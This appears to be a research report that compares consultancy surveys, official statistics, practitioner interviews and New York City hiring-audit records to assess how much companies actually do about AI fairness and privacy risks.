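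IBM reports that 82 percent of these professionals said their organisation had suffered from problems with data or AI models. In the detailed findings, IBM describes these as problems "like bias", which could include missing records or a model that stopped working. The first-page summary changes this to problems "with bias", so a reader who stops there would conclude that four in five organisations had suffered harm from biased AI.

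### Agreement on the order of risks

Privacy scores above fairness, or its closest equivalent, in the Stanford and Accenture survey, Deloitte's 2019 survey, and every McKinsey survey that published figures for both. In the Stanford and Accenture survey, this holds in each region separately. Gallagher's ranking is consistent with this, since it places privacy violations in the top three and bias outside it. The pattern appears across several sponsors, several years and at least two question formats, so it is unlikely to result only from McKinsey's choice of which risks to list.

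The surveys agree less on which risk ranks highest. Privacy came first in the Stanford and Accenture survey, but it ranked behind cybersecurity and AI failures in Deloitte's 2019 survey and behind AI errors and legal risk in Gallagher's. Gallagher's top three, at 57, 56 and 55 percent, are too close to rank with about 1,200 respondents.

Bias ranked near the top in the 2021 survey by Deloitte and the US Chamber of Commerce. About two-thirds of the 250 participants were concerned about algorithmic bias, compared with 56 percent for lack of explainability. BigDATAwire describes the participants as technology experts and the subject as the adoption of AI, with attention to government investment. McKinsey and the Stanford and Accenture researchers asked about respondents' own companies. A person can consider biased AI a serious problem for society but think it has little to do with their employer's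 inventory software. If that explains the difference, fairness ranked low in those surveys because of how executives see their own companies' use of AI, and they may take the general problem quite seriously.

Companies may also do little about fairness because it is difficult to address. According to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, the consultancy BCG found that this difficulty was why companies' responsible AI programmes typically neglected fairness and equity, social and environmental impact, and the way people and AI work together. Fairness does seem harder to address than privacy. A company can buy software that restricts access to personal data, but before it can test a loan model for bias, it has to decide which error rates should be equal across which groups, and it needs data on who belongs to those groups.

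### What the sponsors sell

Deloitte, Accenture, KPMG, BCG and McKinsey all advise companies on AI, and IBM sells software for managing it. They gain if executives believe that AI risks are serious and that most companies are badly prepared for them.

Six weeks after its press release, Deloitte (2020) opened another announcement with the 95 percent figure, this time to launch its Trustworthy AI framework. The framework is a set of principles that Deloitte uses with clients, and the first of its six parts is "fair and impartial use checks." The 95 percent figure was more useful for launching the framework than the 53 percent figure, although only the 53 percent figure comes with a published scale.

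The survey's answer options reflect IBM's commercial interest. One barrier to trustworthy AI that respondents could rate was governance tools "that do not work across all data environments", a problem that a company selling governance tools could offer to fix. It scored highest of the published barriers at 47 percent, compared with 45 percent for building models on biased data, but the difference is within the survey's margin of error.

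The Stanford researchers published their questionnaire, their scoring rules and a list of weaknesses. Their partner, Accenture, put the same survey to commercial use. Its infographic *Responsible AI From Compliance to Confidence* (2024) estimates that a company's AI-related revenue grows by 18 percent on average when it becomes "fully mature" in responsible AI. The infographic also puts 0 percent of the 1,000 companies at the highest stage, "responsible AI pioneers". If full maturity means that stage, Accenture was estimating the benefit of something no company in the sample had achieved. Accenture and Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider that Accenture calls its partner, also surveyed more than 1,000 executives for Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024), which presents responsible AI as a way to get returns on AI investment sooner.

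Coverage of Gallagher's survey discusses executives' worries about AI and the insurance claims that may follow. It reports that one in five respondents from the insurance industry had a client with an AI-related loss in the past year.

These interests give sponsors a reason to prefer high levels of concern and wide gaps in preparedness, so the reported levels deserve more suspicion than the ranking of risks. It is harder to see why a consultancy would want fairness to rank low. A firm that sells bias checks could profit from reporting either that executives worry a lot about bias or that they neglect it, and several firms that sell different things have found much the same ranking.

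## Government and regulator surveys

Unlike consultancies, statistics offices don't sell AI advice. They also start from a list of the companies they want to describe, which matters more when comparing their figures with a consultancy's. In the autumn of 2026, the US Census Bureau estimated that 25 percent of American businesses used AI, while McKinsey's worldwide figure for 2026 was 89 percent.

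### Drawing a sample from a register

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau picks about 1.2 million businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from the Business Register, its list of the country's businesses. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau first sorts the businesses into groups, mostly one for each combination of state and industry, and then picks the same percentage from every group. Texan builders, for example, therefore make up about the same share of the sample as of the list. The bureau splits the sample into six panels and contacts one of them, about 200,000 businesses, every two weeks. The survey excludes farms, private households, religious organisations and government bodies.

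The Census Bureau chooses which businesses to survey, so it knows how likely each one was to be chosen. If it picks one in five, each chosen business represents five, and statisticians can calculate how far such a sample would typically stray from the truth. McKinsey cannot do this because its respondents are volunteers. Nobody knows how likely a given manager is to join its pool, and a manager who has never heard of the pool has no chance of joining. Recruiting more volunteers would give a more precise picture of volunteers, but it wouldn't make them more like other managers. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Census Bureau economists, lists McKinsey's 2023 survey among those with "unrepresentative samples", though it acknowledges that such work has been valuable.

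The official survey has a serious weakness too, because most businesses don't answer it. The response rate was about 16 percent in the winter of 2023–24. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of around 10 percent, or 117,000 businesses, two winters later. The bureau adjusts for this by weighting the replies by state, industry and size. As a simplified example, if 1,000 large hotels receive the survey and 100 reply, each reply counts ten times.

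That works if the 900 hotels that didn't reply resemble the 100 that did. In the second of those winters, 18 percent of businesses reported using AI. If the 90 percent that didn't reply had used it at twice that rate, the true figure would have been 34 percent (0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 36). To match McKinsey's 89 percent, about 97 percent of the non-respondents would have had to use AI. Non-response could make the Census figure badly wrong, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between the two surveys.

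### From 25 percent to 89 percent

The latest Census figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a web page by the consultant Kent Applied that tabulates each reading. Eurostat found that 20.0 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The British government commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, and Technopolis Group, one of the two firms that carried it out, gives a figure of 16 percent.

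| Survey | Period | Whom it describes | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | 1,719 volunteers in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |
| Census Bureau | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Eurostat | 2025 | EU businesses with at least ten workers | Use of any of eight listed technologies | 20% |
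| UK government | February–May 2025 | UK businesses | Use of at least one AI technology | 16% |

#### Company size

The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, so a café with three staff counts as much as a bank. McKinsey surveys individuals, who are concentrated in large companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that 36 percent of McKinsey's 2026 respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which are a tiny fraction of firms in any national economy.

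A Census figure that weights businesses by employment is a fairer comparison with McKinsey's 89 percent. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of businesses were using AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. If the same ratio held in the autumn, the weighted figure would be about 44 percent, closing roughly a third of the gap between the unweighted Census figure and McKinsey's.

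The rate also varied by industry. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was already 50 to 60 percent that winter. Europe also has a gap between large and small firms, which widened from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to AI World.

#### The definition of use

Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", the share of businesses reporting AI use rose almost immediately from about 10 percent to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains why. In the EU, only about 21 percent of the firms that use AI use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales, so the old Census question missed most of what firms were doing with AI.

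Even the Census Bureau's new wording may miss many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed economists projected from the European pattern that about 34 percent of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice the share measured with the new question that November. Their best explanation for the gap is that Eurostat shows firms a list of eight specific technologies, from speech recognition to text generation, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. McKinsey's adoption figure also fell in 2020, when its survey dropped its list of capabilities.

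Firms also have to decide whether an employee having a ChatGPT account counts as the company using AI. In the Census Bureau's second set of extra questions about AI, 22.6 percent of businesses said their employees used AI for work, but only 17.9 percent said the business itself did, according to NC Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

#### Who answers

The Census survey goes to whichever company address the bureau has on file. When the bureau tested its AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and didn't know the company's technical plans. They could tick "do not know", and the bureau includes those answers in the total when it calculates percentages. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses were giving that answer by early December 2026.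 Excluding them would raise a 25 percent share to about 29 percent.

The "do not know" share had risen after the survey's wording changed. Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the new wording to an executive order. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers. The adoption rate barely moved, from 24.6 percent in the last reading before the change to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent.

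Senior executives report much more AI use than the Census respondents do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the difference from the official rates to how the answers are weighted. Central-bank and university economists ran this survey, so high adoption figures evidently do not come only from surveys whose sponsors have a commercial interest.

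McKinsey's percentages on AI risks describe a small and unusual part of the economy. About a fifth of its respondents whose companies use AI report work on fairness. If a fifth of the AI users in the Census survey did the same, that would be about 5 percent of American businesses. The true share is probably lower, since small firms have fewer people to do such work.

### What official surveys ask about privacy and ethics

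Eurostat and the Census Bureau ask businesses that don't use AI, or don't plan to, why not. The answers show whether concerns about privacy or ethics deter companies from using AI. Neither agency asks AI users which risks they are working to reduce, so the surveys can't be used to check the mitigation gap.

Eurostat asks firms with at least ten workers that have considered AI but don't use it why they don't. In 2025, 70 percent of them cited a lack of expertise, 54 percent unclear legal consequences and 53 percent worries about data protection and privacy, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI). Only 18 percent said AI would be of no use to them. The privacy figure was 49 percent in 2024.

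Euronews (2026) reports that 3.45 percent of all businesses cited ethics as a reason for deciding against AI and 7.95 percent cited data protection. Comparing the two outlets' figures suggests that 12 to 15 percent of EU businesses had considered AI and decided against it. The estimate varies with the reason compared, so the outlets may have used slightly different tables. On that estimate, roughly a quarter of the businesses that decided against AI cited ethics, less than half the share that cited privacy.

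Eurostat's survey does not cover finance and insurance, education, or health care, according to the list of industries in the methodological notes reproduced by EU Reporter. It therefore has no data on lenders, insurers, or hospitals, where an unfair model can do some of the worst damage.

The Census Bureau asked its version of the question in two rounds of about three months each. In the first, in the winter of 2023–24, the main reason businesses gave for not planning to use AI was that it did not apply to them. Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of research, puts the national share giving this reason at 80.9 percent. In New Hampshire, 5 percent cited privacy or security and 2.2 percent cited bias, according to Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use expectations*.

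Results for North Carolina from the second round, in the winter of 2025–26, look quite different. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that among businesses with no plans to use AI, 63 percent said it did not apply to them and about 22 percent (about 12 percent of all businesses in the state) cited privacy or security. The five reasons in her written summary do not include bias.

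The two figures come from different states and from differently worded questions, so they do not show that concern about privacy rose fourfold. The first round asked about AI for producing goods or services, while the second asked about AI for any purpose. A roofing company that sees no use for AI in repairing roofs may still hesitate to paste customers' emails into a chatbot.

The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that firms most often cited a lack of need and limited skills as barriers to adopting AI, but those that cited ethical concerns rated them as more serious. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) lists "cybersecurity or privacy concerns" as the barrier most likely to limit AI use. As with Deloitte's combined option, it is unclear how much of this concern is about privacy.

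In official surveys that offer both options, respondents choose privacy about 2.3 times as often as ethics (in the EU) or bias (in New Hampshire). McKinsey's ratio of privacy work to fairness work has ranged from 1.4 to 2.3. The questions differ too much for the similarity of these ratios to mean much, but the official surveys show that privacy ranks ahead of ethics or bias even without McKinsey's volunteer respondents.

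### The financial regulators' survey

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which together supervise Britain's financial firms, have surveyed them about AI three times. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75 percent of firms were using AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

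Only 118 firms took part in the regulators' survey, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares the regulators' 75 percent with the 21 percent for finance and real estate from the government's own telephone survey. The telephone survey includes estate agents and small advisers, so both figures may be right, but the regulators' results, like McKinsey's, mostly describe bigger companies.

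Four of the five highest-rated current risks in the regulators' survey concern data: privacy and protection, quality, security, and "data bias and representativeness". Bias is more prominent here than fairness is in McKinsey's surveys. In the 2022 edition, bias was the leading risk to consumers, and a lack of explainability was the leading risk to firms.

#### Whether regulation raises concern about bias

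Regulation may partly explain financial firms' attention to these risks. Supervisors ask these firms how they treat customers, and the firms have compliance departments to prepare the replies. But banks and insurers also use AI to decide who gets a loan or what a policy costs, so bias would be a problem for them even without supervisors. One could separate these two explanations by comparing finance with an industry that is as heavily regulated but makes few automated decisions about people, such as electricity generation.

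The wording probably helps too, because "data bias and representativeness", unlike "equity and fairness", also suggests problems other than discrimination. If a lender trains its model on very few self-employed borrowers, the model may misjudge their loans and lose the lender money, so a risk manager who cares only about losses could rate this risk highly.

The 2022 results suggest that firms' answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. Firms put bias first when asked about harm to consumers. McKinsey asks which risks the organisation considers relevant. A manager can easily take that to mean risks to the organisation, and wrongly rejecting an applicant usually costs a lender very little.

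#### Answering a supervisor

Firms probably exaggerate less in regulators' surveys than in McKinsey's. A regulator knows which firm is answering, can ask for its records and expects it to be open, so a false claim about bias testing could embarrass the firm at its next inspection. McKinsey's respondents need not name their employer.

Nearly half of the firms using AI in the 2024 survey admitted to having only a "partial understanding" of it, which suggests some candour, since the admission could reflect badly on them with their supervisor. But a firm that rates data bias as a serious risk looks vigilant without revealing any weakness, so firms can please the regulator much more easily through the risk ratings than through the questions about their own competence. This may partly explain the high rating for bias.

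Firms may answer the Bank of England's next survey even more carefully. In 2026 a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). If firms' answers change after that dispute, the change could reflect their view of their supervisor as much as their view of AI.

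The best way to test whether banks answer a regulator differently from a consultancy would be to send the same questions about bias to similar banks, half on the regulator's letterhead and half on a consultancy's. If the banks that heard from the regulator rated the risk higher but claimed fewer controls, that would suggest they wanted to look vigilant and feared the regulator would check their claims.

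## What practitioners say in interviews

A manager who reports on a survey that the company is working to reduce bias doesn't have to say who does the work, what they measure, or whether they could hold back a product. Since 2018, researchers have asked engineers, lawyers, product managers and ethics staff such questions in interviews, usually with a few dozen people per study. Their answers suggest what companies may be doing when managers report this kind of work, and why more managers select privacy than fairness.

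### Fairness work before 2021

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners online. They asked most interviewees to describe fairness problems they had met at each stage of building a product. Teams looked for security flaws before release but often learned of serious bias from customers' complaints or the press. One team, however, used test images designed to catch this kind of bias and found that its image-captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses.

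In the survey, 21 percent said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" and 36 percent said "not at all". The other 43 percent gave answers in between, which McKinsey's yes-or-no question does not allow. About half of those asked whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem said no, but 80 percent of that half suspected they had missed some. McKinsey's low 2025 figure for harm from unfairness may therefore leave out problems that teams suspected but had not found.

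*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova 2020) reports on 26 interviews from late 2019 with people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Few of them had much backing. Eleven volunteered their time outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most described companies that acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. In several cases, volunteers checked a model for bias shortly before launch, and only their results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team. Until then, a manager at such a company could have truthfully reported that it was working on fairness, even though nobody was paid to do it.

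### Who can hold back a launch

By 2022, more companies had staff with "responsible AI" in their job descriptions. Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology and consulting firms. These teams could recommend changes but usually could not require them. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted advice that would delay a release. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

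Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This may have led to more bias tests, but a manager on one of those teams might well have thought of the tests as quality control and left "equity and fairness" unticked on a survey.

Measurement was another difficulty. Companies judged product teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and few had an equivalent for fairness. When one ethics worker recommended software that compares a model's performance across demographic groups, engineers asked him whether the passing mark was 80 or 85 percent, and he often had no answer.

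Reorganisations undid some of the progress practitioners had made through persuasion. An intern on one team had three bosses in three months and could not find out what had been tried in earlier projects. Because the work depended on personal relationships, moving a few managers could end it even if nobody had decided to stop it. In an annual survey, such a company would appear active one year and inactive the next, or the interruption would not show up at all.

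Product managers describe their power more modestly. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States and Britain. The interviewees saw themselves as applying standards that senior leaders set, not as deciding which products should go ahead. Some assumed that another department had dealt with ethical questions. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. The two studies cover different people and years, so they don't show that every company has this gap. But where ethics staff rely on product managers and product managers rely on senior leaders, a survey respondent can report that the company is managing a risk because they assume someone else is handling it.

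### Ticks that mislead in both directions

A company can have responsible AI procedures that its engineers ignore. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, describes an organisation whose governance team wrote risk-assessment templates, coached project teams and explained the process clearly. The researchers interviewed staff and sat in on project meetings, where responsible AI came up once, in passing. Most teams ignored the templates, and one filled them in afterwards only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

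McKinsey's specialist survey goes to people like the members of that governance team, and the controls they know about may not be the ones engineers use. They could sincerely report a control that exists only on paper.

Managers can also be unaware of their company's work on AI risks. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. This is weak evidence, because the six came from the researchers' own networks, but some of the other five probably worked at firms that had such a team. A director the researchers interviewed said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He is senior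 enough that a consultancy would accept his survey answers on the company's behalf.

### What changed after 2022

The picture of volunteers and improvised checks is now partly out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had usually did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. From 2023 on, more participants described established procedures, specialist roles and software for such testing. At some companies, employees' performance targets had come to include documenting how a model performs. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which makes one of the fairness toolkits it discusses, but the studies come mostly from universities.

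Different studies interview different people, so part of this trend could come from who took part. One study in the review avoids this problem because the researcher Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. The sample is small, and the interviews record what practitioners noticed rather than what their companies did.

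More than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. A later study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), drew on 26 interviews covering projects in 23 countries and found that fairness often came second to model performance, deadlines and missing features. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. Someone who confuses the two could report work on fairness when the team had only reduced its overall error rate, which can fall while one group's error rate rises.

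*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a case study of a start-up, shows that an official governance job can change little. The company's AI governance officer worked alone to translate legal requirements for the engineers while the company was pushing to launch products. A 90-minute workshop made the rest of the team aware of the work and involved them in it, but it added no staff time, and the officer kept final responsibility for compliance. More than half of the people Rakova reported on in 2019 also worked alone, and the main difference is that this officer had the job officially.

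### Laws, job titles and budgets

The interviews and related studies partly support a common explanation for privacy's lead over fairness, which is that privacy work has laws, job titles and budgets while fairness work has none. Each part of that explanation needs correcting.

#### Laws

Some industries do have laws on fairness. Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, asked practitioners about their attempts to use demographic data to test for bias. In hiring, American companies could apply the federal employment regulator's rule of thumb that there may be discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a screening tool passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 70 percent, which is below the 80 percent threshold, so the tool fails. The engineers in Ali and colleagues' study wanted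 this kind of passing mark but could not get one.

At some lenders, compliance staff also had the power to stop a model. They estimated applicants' race from surnames and addresses, used the estimates to test the finished model for discrimination, and sent it back if it failed. The engineers never saw the race data, partly so that they could not design around the test.

Privacy law often made fairness work harder, so a company may do less about fairness partly because it takes privacy seriously. The GDPR, the law that McKinsey's specialists cited most often, gives special protection to data about race. Most companies that Andrus and colleagues covered had data on age and gender, but few practitioners outside employment, health care and some financial services could see data on race. Legal and privacy teams often refused requests to collect more, even though Britain's data protection regulator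 had explained that the law does not forbid using sensitive data to detect bias.

Anti-discrimination law can discourage companies from testing for bias. Lawyers worried that a test revealing bias could later be used as evidence against the company, especially if it had no plan to fix the problem. A privacy review is less risky in this way because a company can usually respond to a bad result by collecting or keeping less data.

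Laws do not guarantee that companies carry out fairness testing. In the studies of finance, hiring and health care that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies often formally required the testing but rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the right expertise.

#### Job titles

Privacy work is an established occupation. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 advertisements for privacy-related jobs from the summer of 2025. They grouped the job titles into 22 families, including privacy counsel (59 advertisements), privacy analyst (48) and privacy officer (33). The leading privacy certificate appeared 373 times and the GDPR, an EU law, 594 times, although all the jobs were in the United States.

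The researchers searched for privacy job titles, so they have no matching count for fairness. Deng and colleagues found new titles such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, so the claim that fairness has no job titles is less true than it was in 2019. But those jobs cover several risks, not only fairness.

Privacy staff are also taking on AI. About half of the job advertisements mention artificial intelligence, and some add it to an existing post, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". A privacy lawyer who takes on a company's AI risks will probably start with personal data, because they have training in it and a procedure to follow. The advertisements can't confirm this, since they describe who an employer hopes to hire, not what that person ends up doing.

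#### Budgets

The claim about budgets has the weakest support, since none of these studies compares what companies spend on the two risks. Ethics staff did describe having to ask product teams for money to relabel a biased dataset. They also wanted formal checks for their own work like those that privacy and security already had.

Smith and colleagues' survey suggests a different explanation, that many privacy measures take almost no effort. Of their respondents, 46.9 percent said they considered privacy and took steps to protect data, while 30.0 percent said they tested for bias. The ratio is about 1.6, similar to McKinsey's. One person can keep customers' records out of a chatbot without asking permission, whereas a bias test usually needs a team. Consistent with this, respondents whose companies offered clear incentives for responsible AI were significantly more likely to test for bias,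 but not significantly more likely to protect data.

The result for privacy is uncertain. The estimated odds ratio was 1.55, so if 40 in 100 people protected data without incentives, about 51 in 100 would do so with them. That is a sizeable difference, but with only 303 people surveyed, it could not be distinguished from chance. The two options also differed in difficulty, since "consider data privacy implications & take actions" is much easier to do than "conduct fairness / bias testing".

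### Who agrees to talk

Interviews can show that something happens, but not how common it is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products the press had criticised for bias, and they warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. If so, typical teams were doing less. The people who declined to speak to Ali and colleagues could have described better or worse practice, since companies with strict lawyers may also have strict controls.

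Interviews, like surveys, have the problem that people are describing their own work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) sent European AI developers the questions about privacy in advance, and they caution that this may have encouraged answers that looked good. Ethics staff, by contrast, have a reason to describe their leaders as unsupportive, because they want more authority and money.

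### Agreement and disagreement with the surveys

Privacy ranks first in both interviews and executive surveys. Four of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed asked practitioners to compare several concerns, and privacy ranked highest in all four. Fairness was among the higher priorities in two of those studies and among the lower ones in the other two, so its low rank in McKinsey's surveys may partly reflect the views of managers rather than those of the people who build the systems.

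Interviews and surveys both find that companies are short of capacity, but they differ on who is responsible. In 2021, McKinsey's respondents gave lack of capacity most often as their reason for not addressing risks. Few of the specialists in McKinsey's latest survey blamed a lack of executive support, while nearly all the studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention a lack of organisational support. Some of McKinsey's respondents may be the executives whose support is at issue. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because nearly half of the specialists named limited budgets, which executives set.

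The interviews and surveys are harder to reconcile on trends. Practitioners say fairness testing has become much more organised since 2023, but McKinsey's general survey shows only a modest rise in work on fairness since 2020, and its specialist survey shows, if anything, a fall. The interviews come largely from Western companies, many of them in technology, while the general survey now includes many companies that are new to AI. The survey question also sets no minimum effort, so a company with one volunteer checking its models in 2020 and a paid team of ten in 2025 would have given the same answer in both years.

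## Company records and disclosures compared with survey answers

In the autumn of 2023, researchers searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits of automated hiring tools, which a New York City law had just begun to require. They found audits from 18 employers. They could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because it covers only some uses of these tools and employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

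Unlike survey answers, these records name the company, and anyone can inspect them. But survey firms publish only totals, so outsiders cannot match a record to an individual answer. They can only compare groups of companies, and each type of record covers a different group.

| Record | What it measures | Whom it covers | What a blank can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring audits in New York City | Action, if the employer publishes it | Employers that use certain hiring tools | No such tool, no audit, or an unpublished audit |
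| Risk statements in US annual reports | Disclosure to investors | Companies that file with the US markets regulator | The company sees no risk worth mentioning to investors |
| Published AI policies | Disclosure | 2,972 mostly large companies worldwide | No policy, or an unpublished one |
| AI developers' test results and transparency scores | Disclosure | A small number of developers | No test, or an unpublished result |

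### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio", which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5, below the 0.8 in the federal four-fifths rule, complies as long as the employer publishes the number.

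In the search described in *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 14 audits and 12 notices to applicants among the 267 employers with openings in the city, and four audits and one notice among the other 124 employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. The Cornell sample came mostly from employers that hire the university's graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

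#### Why a missing audit proves little

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. Two companies can therefore use identical software and only one of them needs an audit. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- the employer uses no such tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
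- it has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk;
- it notifies applicants by email or post;
- it published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are not, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, which is a stronger response than publishing an audit but isn't reflected in the count.

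The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. If half did, about a tenth of those complied, but if only a tenth did, about half of those complied.

#### What the published audits leave out

The published results look better than they should. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Companies have a clear motive to hold back a bad result because, as Andrus and colleagues reported, lawyers worry about creating evidence of bias.

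Employers may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. They left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. One way this could happen is if an audit combines roles. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool passes half of each group. For analyst jobs there are 200 of each, and the tool passes 100 white applicants and 40 Black ones. Overall it passes 50 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black ones, a ratio of 0.9, but the ratio for analysts alone is 0.4. The city's rules also let employers pool their data with other companies that use the same vendor's model, which can hide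 a problem at one employer in the same way.

An audit is still better evidence of action than a yes to McKinsey's question about mitigation, because someone had to do the calculations. But it covers only hiring and promotion, so a bank that audits its recruitment software may never have tested its loan model.

### Official reviews of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

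Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. These were the employers that appeared to be obeying the law. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has established how many were real violations, or how many of the 32 companies they involved. The review also does not show what the larger group of employers, those without published audits, were doing.

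The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to know whether a tool scored them or whether the law covers it, so the small number of complaints is not evidence that employers are complying.

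The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations, though it might look at some of them.

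*Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power under the law to look for violators proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The Comptroller is probably right, since the department defended itself by citing a lack of resources.

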